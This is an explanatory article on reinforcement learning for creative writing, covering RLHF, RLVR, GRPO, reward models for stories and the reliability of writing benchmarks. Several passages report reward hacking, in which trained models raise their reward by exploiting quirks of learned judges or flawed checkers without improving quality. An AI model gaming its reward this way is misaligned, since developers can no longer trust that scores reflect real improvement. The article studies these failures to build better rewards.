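# Whether reinforcement learning is closing the gap between open-ended writing and checkable tasks

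## What the gap is and when it opened

A large language model is a program that produces text one short piece, or token, at a time. Most of what it can do comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of existing text. Developers then train it further, and one of their main tools is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a scoring system gives the answer a number (the reward), and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each text it produces during training a rollout.

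In checkable tasks, a program can easily supply the reward by checking the answer to a sum against the known result or running tests on code. Open-ended writing, such as stories, essays and poems, has many good answers and no answer key. In 2023 models already wrote fiction far below professional standard, but they were also poor at competition mathematics. Since 2024 reinforcement learning has improved them very quickly on checkable tasks. Many people who follow the field are therefore only partly right about the date when they assume that writing fell behind in 2024 because it lacked a check.

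### From word count to voice

Checkable tasks and open-ended writing are at opposite ends of a scale, and a single request can span the whole scale. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example, invented to resemble OpenAI customers' prompts, that asks for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home.

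A user might also ask for the story to be 450 to 500 words long, with a title inside double square brackets. Both conditions come from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of instructions that a program can verify. A few lines of code can check both conditions, applying the same standard to the ten-thousandth story as to the first.

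Plot consistency is harder to check. Suppose the bear cannot swim in the first paragraph but races the seal to a reef in the fourth. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) defines a statement φ in a story as a continuity error if all the story's other statements together imply that φ is false. The paper had to widen this definition to include the beliefs that readers bring to a story. Nothing in the bear's story states that getting to a reef requires swimming, so a program that only compares sentences will miss the error.

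A model's ability to spot plot errors can be checked if the errors are planted deliberately. Ahuja and colleagues had a language model pick a fact from the first act of a human-written story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts, so that the later acts would contradict the first. At least three people checked each result, and about 70% of some 300 altered stories passed. Almost all the early-2025 models tested did little better than chance at telling whether a story of 1,200 to 4,000 words contained such an error.

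Readers may also consider whether the bear's story has a distinctive voice or a subtext. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with eight creative-writing experts to turn such questions into 14 yes-or-no tests, including one for subtext. No program can run that test by rule, but people can, with moderate agreement. When three experts answered the same question about the same story, their agreement averaged 0.41 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

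Surprisingly, the experts agreed most (0.66) on subtext and originality of theme, and least (0.27) on whether a story was coherent and on its balance of scene and exposition. The measure is sensitive to how lopsided the answers are, so single figures should be read with caution. Still, how easily a program can check a quality is a poor guide to how much people agree about it.

### Where the reward comes from

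The older way to reward a story is to base the reward on people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Ouyang and colleagues' version at OpenAI, 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the researchers ran reinforcement learning using proximal policy optimization (PPO), with the reward model's score as the reward.

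The contractors later preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Open-ended generation, the category that includes the bear story, made up 45.6% of the prompts behind the rankings. So reinforcement learning was being used to train models on writing by 2022, two years before the method that people now credit for the progress in mathematics got its name.

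That name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF and swaps the reward model for a checking function. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy learns to maximize

v(x, y) − β × KL

where v is a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. The Tulu team used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, and the other half carried IFEval-style constraints on the form of a text, so RLVR covered the checkable edge of writing from the beginning. Gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics and from 81.1% to 82.4% on checkable instructions. The team also tried adding a reward model's score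 to the checker's verdict on mathematics, found the results noisier, and advised against it.

Much of the later work uses a different algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto choice for RLVR. PPO needs an additional network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer competes with its siblings:

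advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy tries a mathematics problem four times and the checker returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean reward is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones. Because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, training also makes a clumsy step inside a correct solution more likely.

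If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the lone success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

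The formula applies equally well to stories, as long as something scores them. *DeepSeekMath* paired GRPO with a learned reward model, though one trained on correct and incorrect solutions. But if a reward model scores four bear stories 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, the mean is 7.0, the standard deviation is about 0.07, and the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A difference of 0.2 points now pushes the policy harder than the difference between right and wrong did in the first example, and the policy learns from it even if it is only a quirk of the reward model.

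### Mathematics, essays and fiction in 2023

If writing fell behind only because of RLVR, models from before RLVR should have been about as good at writing as at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) allows a rough test, because it compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on exams made for people. These include the GRE (an American admission test for graduate school), AP exams (for high-school students), the AMC 10 (a school mathematics competition) and Codeforces (a site for programming contests).

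| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (multiple choice) | 154 of 170 (63rd percentile) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
| GRE Writing (essays) | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AP English Language | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) | 2 of 5 (14th–44th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AMC 10 | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
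| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

In early 2023, GPT-4 was no better at hard checkable tasks than at open-ended writing. It wrote poor literature essays, did no better at competition mathematics, and did worse at competitive programming. It did have a lead on easier checkable tasks, solving 92% of a set of grade-school word problems, though OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in pre-training.

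The two GRE rows complicate the case for blaming reinforcement learning. From one model generation to the next, the score on the language test with an answer key rose from good to nearly perfect, while the essay score did not change. OpenAI attributed the exam results mainly to pre-training, and the base GPT-4 did as well on average on multiple-choice questions as the version with RLHF. This suggests that such a gap can appear without RLVR. The evidence is weak, though, because the essay scales are coarse and because the score on the bar exam, which includes essays, rose from around the 10th percentile to around the 90th.

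The evidence is better for fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, reduced each to a one-sentence plot, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from every plot. Ten experts (creative writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers) applied the 14 tests to the resulting 48 stories without knowing who had written them, with three experts judging each story. On average, the *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%. Chakrabarty and colleagues summarize this as models passing three to ten times less often than professionals. Experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in its group of four 89% of the time.

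The gap was wider on some tests than on others. GPT-4's and Claude's stories passed the narrative pacing test more than half the time, compared with 94.4% for the magazine's stories. On the subtext test, the magazine's stories passed 88.9% of the time, GPT-4's 11.1% and Claude's 5.6%.

This is a harsh standard, and a different one from the exams. The human authors included Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, while the AMC percentiles compare a model with schoolchildren. The sample had no amateur stories because the researchers found them difficult and expensive to collect. GPT-4 passed about three times as many tests as GPT-3.5, so story writing did improve between the two models, even though GRE essay scores did not.

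### What o1 and R1 changed

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's general model at the time. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On Codeforces, GPT-4o scored in the 11th percentile and o1 in the 89th. o1's accuracy also kept rising as OpenAI used more computation for the reinforcement learning.

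OpenAI then showed people anonymous pairs of answers to difficult open-ended prompts, one from GPT-4o and one from o1-preview, an early version of o1. People preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks. The news summary *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that raters preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. This is the clearest early sign that checkable tasks and open-ended writing were improving at different rates. It does not show why, because OpenAI did not publish which tasks it used in o1's reinforcement learning. The training may have included few writing tasks, or the method may not work on writing.

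The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to GRPO, with rewards based only on rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The researchers chose not to use a learned reward model for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. They also found that R1-Zero had limited writing ability and that its output was hard to read.

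DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages and tested the model after each one. Two of the tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, use a version of GPT-4 to compare two models' responses to general requests, some of which involve writing. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 picks its response.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | rule-based rewards only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
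| R1 Dev1 | fresh start: imitation of a few thousand readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | imitation of about 800,000 examples, some of them writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, with preference rewards near the end | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning, the step from Dev1 to Dev2, added 15 points on the AIME. On the two tests of general requests, it produced a small gain on one and a small loss on the other. In the last stage, mathematics scores hardly changed, while the AlpacaEval win rate rose by about 25 points.

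That last stage applied reinforcement learning to writing. Its general prompts included creative writing, editing and role-play, and a reward model that DeepSeek had trained on 66,000 preference pairs scored the responses. A lack of reinforcement learning on writing therefore can't explain weak prose from R1 or from the OpenAI models of 2022.

DeepSeek used the preference reward in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps when training R1, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure. In one run the reward kept rising while the model's Codeforces performance fell. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning without one remained an open problem.

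Some of the 25-point gain may also reflect a closer fit to the preferences of automatic judges rather than better answers. DeepSeek used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people to judge its preference pairs. The judging prompts followed the format of ArenaHard, one of the two benchmarks that later showed the improvement. Human votes gave some support for the gain. A week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between anonymous answers, in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. But those votes cover all kinds of requests, so they are weak evidence about stories in particular.

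### Skill, rate and measurement

People use "the gap" for at least three things, and each has its own date.

A gap in skill is the distance between a model's work and some human standard. In fiction, the gap was already wide in 2023, before RLVR. Models also had a gap in mathematics and programming, as the AMC 10 and Codeforces scores show. With o1 and R1, that gap largely closed at the level of school and programming competitions, which left writing looking like the exception even if it had not become any worse.

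The gap in the rate of improvement is newer. The evidence from before 2024 is mixed, since essay scores stayed flat while fiction scores tripled. The difference in speed became hard to deny in September 2024, when one model gained 62 percentage points on the AIME but raters preferred its predecessor to an early version of it for personal writing. This is the part of the gap that opened with RLVR and that better rewards for writing could plausibly close.

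The measurement gap is the oldest of the three, and it limits what anyone can find out about the gaps in skill and rate. Marking another AIME answer costs almost nothing. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid an expert $80 to assess four stories, which took two hours or more. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million rollouts in training (512 at each of 10,400 steps). If they had been stories, paying one expert to assess each at $20 a story would have cost over $100 million, compared with the roughly $202,000 that DeepSeek estimated for the whole training run.

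In 2023, language models were no substitute for expert judges. When Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their 14 tests to the same three models that had written the stories, the models' verdicts barely correlated with the experts'. Later model judges do better. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *StoryAlign* that the best existing judge they tried picked the preferred story out of four 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

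## How reward models learn to score writing

Reward models score rollouts in place of human readers, who would be too expensive to hire for every one. The policy learns from a reward model's mistakes as well as its good judgments, so both the kind and the number of mistakes matter.

### From pairs to scores

The usual way to turn preferences into scores goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Their formula gives every text a score r and puts the probability that a reader prefers text A to text B at

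P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose three versions of the bear story have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With a one-point lead, the first should be preferred to the second by about 73% of readers, and so should the second to the third. The first leads the third by two points, so about 88% should prefer the first. Adding 10 to all three scores would change none of these predictions, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If most readers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that.

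A reward model has to learn the scores from the choices. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, did this in the standard way. They added a layer to a language model that turns its final internal state into one number, and then adjusted all the model's weights to reduce

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

If the model gives the chosen story a 2 and the rejected one a 1, the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. Researchers call the trained model a scalar reward model because it outputs only a number.

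A generative reward model usually reads both texts in a pair together, writes a critique and then picks the better one. Each training pair is labeled with the text readers preferred, so judging stories is a checkable task even though writing them is not. Developers can therefore train the model with RLVR, rewarding it when its choice matches the label.

The check is weak, though. In mathematics, a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer, but a judge guessing between two stories is right half the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that when a lucky verdict comes with a bad critique, training reinforces both.

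When a judge reads two texts together, their order also affects its verdict. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests one such judge on pairs of responses to detailed instructions. Its accuracy was 29.6% with the responses in one order and 75.8% with them swapped. A scalar model can't have this problem because it reads each text alone.

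### What a judge's accuracy is worth

Suppose a judge picks the better of two texts with probability p, and gives its pick a reward of +1 and the other text −1. The better text's average reward is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

On a scale where a judge that is always right gives a signal of 1 and a coin toss gives 0, 53% accuracy gives 0.06 and 78% gives 0.56, about nine times as strong. The practical difference is larger because the rewards used in training are noisy. The average reward reaches twice its typical sampling error after about 1,100 comparisons at 53% accuracy, but after only about nine at 78%.

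The same quantity turns up in research on checkers for mathematics and code, which also make mistakes. There it has the name J:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is one minus the sum of the reward model's false-positive and false-negative rates, so it equals 2p − 1 if both rates are 1 − p. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO the average difference in advantage between good and bad answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. A smaller positive J mainly slows the improvement.

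Training can work despite a lot of random error in the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the mathematics questions, which reduced J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped just 30%.

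*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has similar results for code. The policy's unit-test reward peaked at 0.892 when both of the checker's error rates were 5%, and at 0.869 when both were 30%. This drop is a little bigger than it looks, because a checker with both rates at 50%, which carries no information, still gave a peak of 0.781.

Consistent errors in a checker are much more dangerous than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on sums with decimal numbers, where the researchers could control which mistakes the checker made. Random errors delayed training but left final performance about the same. When the checker wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature, progress stalled or collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that when one checker tended to accept wrong answers containing "python", the share of sums that the policy got right fell to 0.6%, compared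 with 85.6% under a clean checker. When a feature caused wrong answers to be accepted only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

Two reward models for stories could both be 78% accurate but affect training differently. If the first model's mistakes are scattered, they average out with more training, but if the second's all favor stories that end with a moral, the policy learns to end every story with one. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, so it helps to know where a test's labels come from and what kinds of text it covers.

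### Upvotes as a measure of quality

The largest of the three main tests uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. Because earlier stories have longer to collect votes, they kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later. They also required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a difference of at least 25%. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer pairs for the test.

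The cleaning helped. Without the timing rule, small reward models leveled off at 65% accuracy, even though they were trained on many more pairs. With the timing rule but without the length balancing, they leveled off at 70% and mostly picked the longer story.

The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes on 73% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reached 70% or 71%, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters agreed on only 58%. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the Reddit pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, reached 78%. Training on votes thus raised the signal, 2p − 1, from 0.16 to 0.56 for a model of this size. None of the off-the-shelf judges is newer than 2025, so current models may do better.

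Upvotes measure what the members of one forum enjoy in stories of about 550 words. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winners often had a twist or surprising humor, while many losers felt dry. They also trained a very simple model on a few interpretable features, and it predicted 61% of the results. Detailed inner thoughts counted in a story's favor, while a sustained focus on a first-person narrator's perspective counted against it. These are real literary qualities, but an editor might weigh them differently.

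A bigger worry is that a policy's rollouts differ from Reddit posts. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers compared each pair and chose the reward model's favorite 56.4% of the time. That is a signal of only 0.13, even though the stories came from opposite ends of the model's ranking. Because readers disagree with each other, no judge could have reached 100%, but the drop from 78% is still steep.

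The model did no better on five sets of writing comparisons published by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which consist largely of machine-written text and edited drafts. It got 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. On one of those four, named after *Art or Artifice?*, the study with the *New Yorker* stories, it got 68 of 144 pairs right. A model that predicts Reddit votes well evidently can't judge everything that people mean by good writing.

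### When both texts are competent

*Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance and the research community M-A-P, introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test taste separately from the ability to spot errors. The researchers had 20 language models write responses in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit for publication. The final set has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs.

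To enter the set, a pair needed two of three annotators to agree on which text was better, and a score difference of at least one point. The score difference is the stricter filter, because two of three annotators always agree if each picks a side.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9%. The researchers concluded that current reward models mainly detect objective errors and have little basis for scoring writing without them. The reward models' full results vary more than the averages show.

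| Reward model | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

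RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% in English is far above chance, since random guessing would rarely get more than 53% of 1,200 pairs right. AceMath was made for mathematics, so its failure is weak evidence about reward models for prose. Its English results also match Skywork-Gemma's in seven of the eight genres and differ by exactly one point in the eighth. Two models this different are very unlikely to agree that closely, so the most likely explanation is a copying error. Leaving out AceMath's English row would raise the scalar average only slightly and wouldn't change the main finding that most of these models scored close to chance.

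The claims about genre are weaker because they rest on few pairs. *Beyond Correctness* emphasizes large swings within a single model, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play. The 18.2% is 2 out of 11, and nearly all the other Chinese poetry scores are also consistent with 11 pairs. The role-play scores are consistent with 13 pairs, despite a stated minimum of 20 per category. Random guessing would get at most 2 or at least 9 of 11 pairs right about one time in 15, so a few of the paper's 21 models should get scores that extreme by chance. The English scores for scripts and poetry rest on about 23 and 25 pairs, which is not much better.

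The result for one genre, Chinese promotional writing, does look solid. All 14 untrained judges scored below 50% on it, and the percentages imply that it had 118 pairs. OpenAI's o3 did worst, at 28.0%, a signal of −0.44. A policy trained on o3's choices would learn to write advertisements that these annotators liked less. The cause is unclear, but the judges may have favored rigid templates, such as a subheading on every paragraph, which the annotators' guidelines penalized.

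The length matching was also loose. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Very long texts account for part of this gap, and the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. Fein and colleagues controlled for length much more strictly.

### Human stories against machine stories

StoryRMB, the best-of-four test by Xia and colleagues, has 1,133 sets of four stories written for the same premise. In 624 sets, language models wrote all four stories and four other language models scored them. If the scores broadly agreed, people checked the ranking and kept it when they could not decide. In the 230 sets where the scores did not, people ranked the stories themselves. The other 509 sets each contain one human story from r/WritingPrompts and three machine-written ones. For these, the researchers assumed that the human story was best, asked annotators to confirm it,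 and dropped 91 sets in which the annotators were unsure.

GPT-4o was the best existing judge, at 66.3%. To improve on it, the researchers trained StoryReward on roughly 100,000 pairs. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.5% to 75.0%. It raised a Llama model of the same size from 24.3% to 61.4%, still below GPT-4o, so the choice of starting model mattered a lot.

These percentages are not comparable with those for pairs, because guessing gets only 25%. Extending the Bradley–Terry formula to four candidates gives a rough conversion. If the three rejected stories are equally good, 66.3% corresponds to about 86% on pairs, and 75.0% to 90%. Both are well above the best result on the Reddit test. The differences in quality may be larger in StoryRMB, but models also helped choose many of its winners, so a high score may only reflect agreement with those models.

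Another result from Xia and colleagues fits that suspicion. They tested a common method of automatic evaluation, in which a language model scores each story. The method identified the labeled winner in 94% of the all-machine sets but only 54% of the sets that included a human story.

Existing reward models did much worse on the sets where a human-written story won, which suggests that they favor machine-written stories. This could also explain why four of the eight scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A judge that never picked the human story and chose at random in the all-machine sets would score about 14% overall, and the worst reward model, QRM, scored 14.9%. Training on rewards from such a model would push a policy away from human prose, even when it is better.

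Xia and colleagues first tried training a reward model on pairs in which the human story always wins, but it scored below 30%. They suspect it learned to recognize superficial signs of human authorship and ignored the quality of the story.

Their final training set uses several less direct methods of labeling pairs. For about 10,000 pairs, two language models continued the same human story, but only one could see the human author's continuation. The researchers labeled that model's version the winner. In about 30,000 pairs, the winner was a human story and the loser was a version that a language model had deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending. About 6,000 pairs compared two human stories and used readership to pick the winner. The remaining pairs make up more than half of the total, and language models supplied both the stories and the labels for most of them.

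StoryReward also did well in a test whose labels came only from people. Annotators ranked 16 machine-written stories for each of about 100 premises, and the test compared the stories to which each reward model gave its highest score. StoryReward's top story ranked below a rival model's in fewer than 30% of cases. But its top stories had more extreme variation in sentence length than the reference stories did, and the researchers think it may treat such variation as a sign of quality. If so, a policy trained on its scores could easily learn to vary sentence length in the same way.

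### Whether a written critique helps

If good taste requires reasoning, generative reward models should have an advantage on writing. *Beyond Correctness* seems to offer the strongest evidence for this, though much of the advantage it reports comes from one model. Its summary compares 81.8% for generative reward models with 52.7% for scalar ones, but 81.8% is that one model's score in one language. All three generative models average 64.6% over both languages. The other two average 58.1%, with scores from 50.3% to 62.6%, and the best scalar model matches the better of them in English.

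There are also reasons to doubt the top score. The paper's discussion section gives the best bilingual reward model a score of 62.5%, which is inconsistent with the 81.8% and 73.3% in the table. The same model's score on English scripts, 85.9%, doesn't match any whole number of pairs out of 22 or 23, though every other model's score does.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* retested the model on the English pairs, where it scored 59.8%. The smaller of the other two generative models scored 57.4%, close to its original 56.8%, so not every model's score changed much between the two evaluations. The best model in the new comparison scored 63.2%. Until someone explains the discrepancy in the first model's scores, about 60% is the safer figure.

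Other tests had the opposite result. Fein and colleagues trained one judge to answer only "A" or "B", and it did about as well as their scalar model. When they trained a judge to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 72%. That judge had learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which got only 70% on the test, so the problem may be those explanations rather than reasoning in general. In *RMGAP* (2026), a scalar model got 67.7% on writing and a generative one got 62.4%. The generative model did better on reasoning tasks, at 65.7%, and the researchers suggest that long texts with a lot of surface variation may distract such models.

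Li and colleagues tried to improve the critiques themselves, in work published in October 2026. They had 12,000 pairs for which people had explained their preference, and 48,000 with only a label. From the human explanations they trained a second model, MetaCritic, to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. MetaCritic then marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong in the judge's critique, and combines the counts into a score:

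q = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / 9, or 0.67. The judge gets no reward for a wrong verdict, however good its critique, and 1 plus a bonus proportional to q for a right one, so a well-argued choice gets more than a lucky guess. If all the judge's attempts at a pair are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal, so the judge retries one attempt with MetaCritic's notes but without the correct answer. The finished judge doesn't need MetaCritic, which learned its standards from the explained pairs but can also apply them to the other 48,000.

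The method brought modest gains on writing. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge, accuracy on the Reddit test was 66.7% after training on verdicts alone and 69.6% with the full method. On WQ-Arena, another writing benchmark, it rose from 61.9% to 65.2%. A smaller Qwen model improved by 2.4 points on the Reddit test and 5.1 points on WQ-Arena.

The critiques' contribution to the Reddit result is less certain. The Gemma model reached 69.3% with direct preference optimization, a simpler method that uses only the labels. Although the training data included some of the Reddit pairs, every version scored well below the 78% that Fein and colleagues' scalar model reached after training on Reddit pairs alone.

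The critiques themselves improved more clearly. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to compare them with human critiques on a general-purpose dataset, only in cases where the judge had picked the right answer. Without the bonus for good critiques, 25.8% of these correct verdicts rested on an unreliable critique, compared with 17.1% with the bonus.

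## Training a writer on learned and constructed rewards

Accuracy on test pairs doesn't establish how useful a reward model is for training, so researchers have to train a writing model with it and ask people to read the output.

Researchers have trained writing models with two kinds of reward. Learned rewards come from a model trained on preferences. Constructed rewards come from an exercise built around the writing, such as a quiz or a game, whose outcome a program can check.

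### Comparing rollouts with each other

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write, mainly in Chinese, straight from pre-training. They used a generative reward model built on the same base model. Given two responses, the reward model writes criteria that suit the request, critiques the responses, and then scores each from 0 to 10.

The judge learned from about 10,000 pairs of written responses with a known preference. To teach it the format, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 of the pairs in both orders, and kept the 500 that Claude got right both times. GRPO then rewarded the judge for giving the preferred response the higher score. The procedure discards pairs that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong. Late in training, these made up over 95% of the pairs, so the researchers stopped early.

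GRPO needs a numerical score for every rollout, but this judge only compares two rollouts at a time. Comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 comparisons. Jia and colleagues' algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), instead picks one rollout at random as a reference and compares the others with it. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and every other rollout gets −1. BRPO uses these advantages without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

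Suppose the policy writes eight bear stories, and the judge's preferences consistently rank them from A (best) to H (worst). If C is drawn as the reference, A and B get +1 and D to H get −1. C cannot beat itself, so the formula gives it −1 as well. If F is drawn, A to E get +1 and the other three get −1. So D is punished under one draw and reinforced under the other.

BRPO also discards a group when the rewards are too lopsided, which happens when

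|sum of rewards| / number of rollouts > 0.6

With C as the reference, the sum is 2 − 6 = −4 and the ratio is 0.5, so the group is kept. With B, the sum is 1 − 7 = −6 and the ratio is 0.75, so the group is discarded. It is also discarded with A or H, which leaves C to G as usable references. Averaged over those five, A and B get +1, C gets 0.6, D gets 0.2, E gets −0.2, F gets −0.6, and G and H get −1. A single draw of the reference gives a crude signal, but over many draws the policy receives most of the ranking. The reward ignores how strongly one story is preferred over another, so a trivial preference pushes the policy as hard as a strong one.

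The team applied the method to both the base model and a model already fine-tuned for writing, and in each case compared it with GRPO using a scalar reward model.

| Start | Training | WritingBench (of 10) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model | scalar reward, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model | pairwise reward, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned writer | none | 8.56 | 3.31 |
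| Fine-tuned writer | scalar reward, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned writer | pairwise reward, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

WritingBench is a public set of writing requests, from academic papers to advertisements, with an automatic judge. The highest WritingBench score in the table, 8.87, went to a model whose responses had begun turning into gibberish during training. That should lower confidence in any gain that rests on WritingBench alone. The in-house scores come from a reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on responses to the same 211 requests. They report that it agrees well with people, but it is not an independent measure.

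The scalar reward model was more accurate than the generative model, picking the preferred text 64.7% of the time on creative and cultural writing, compared with 57.5%. That makes its signal (2p − 1) about twice as strong. Its mistakes were probably more consistent. When the base model was trained on the scalar reward, remarks on how well the text met the request made up 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero. But the two runs also used different algorithms, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pairwise judge from that of BRPO.

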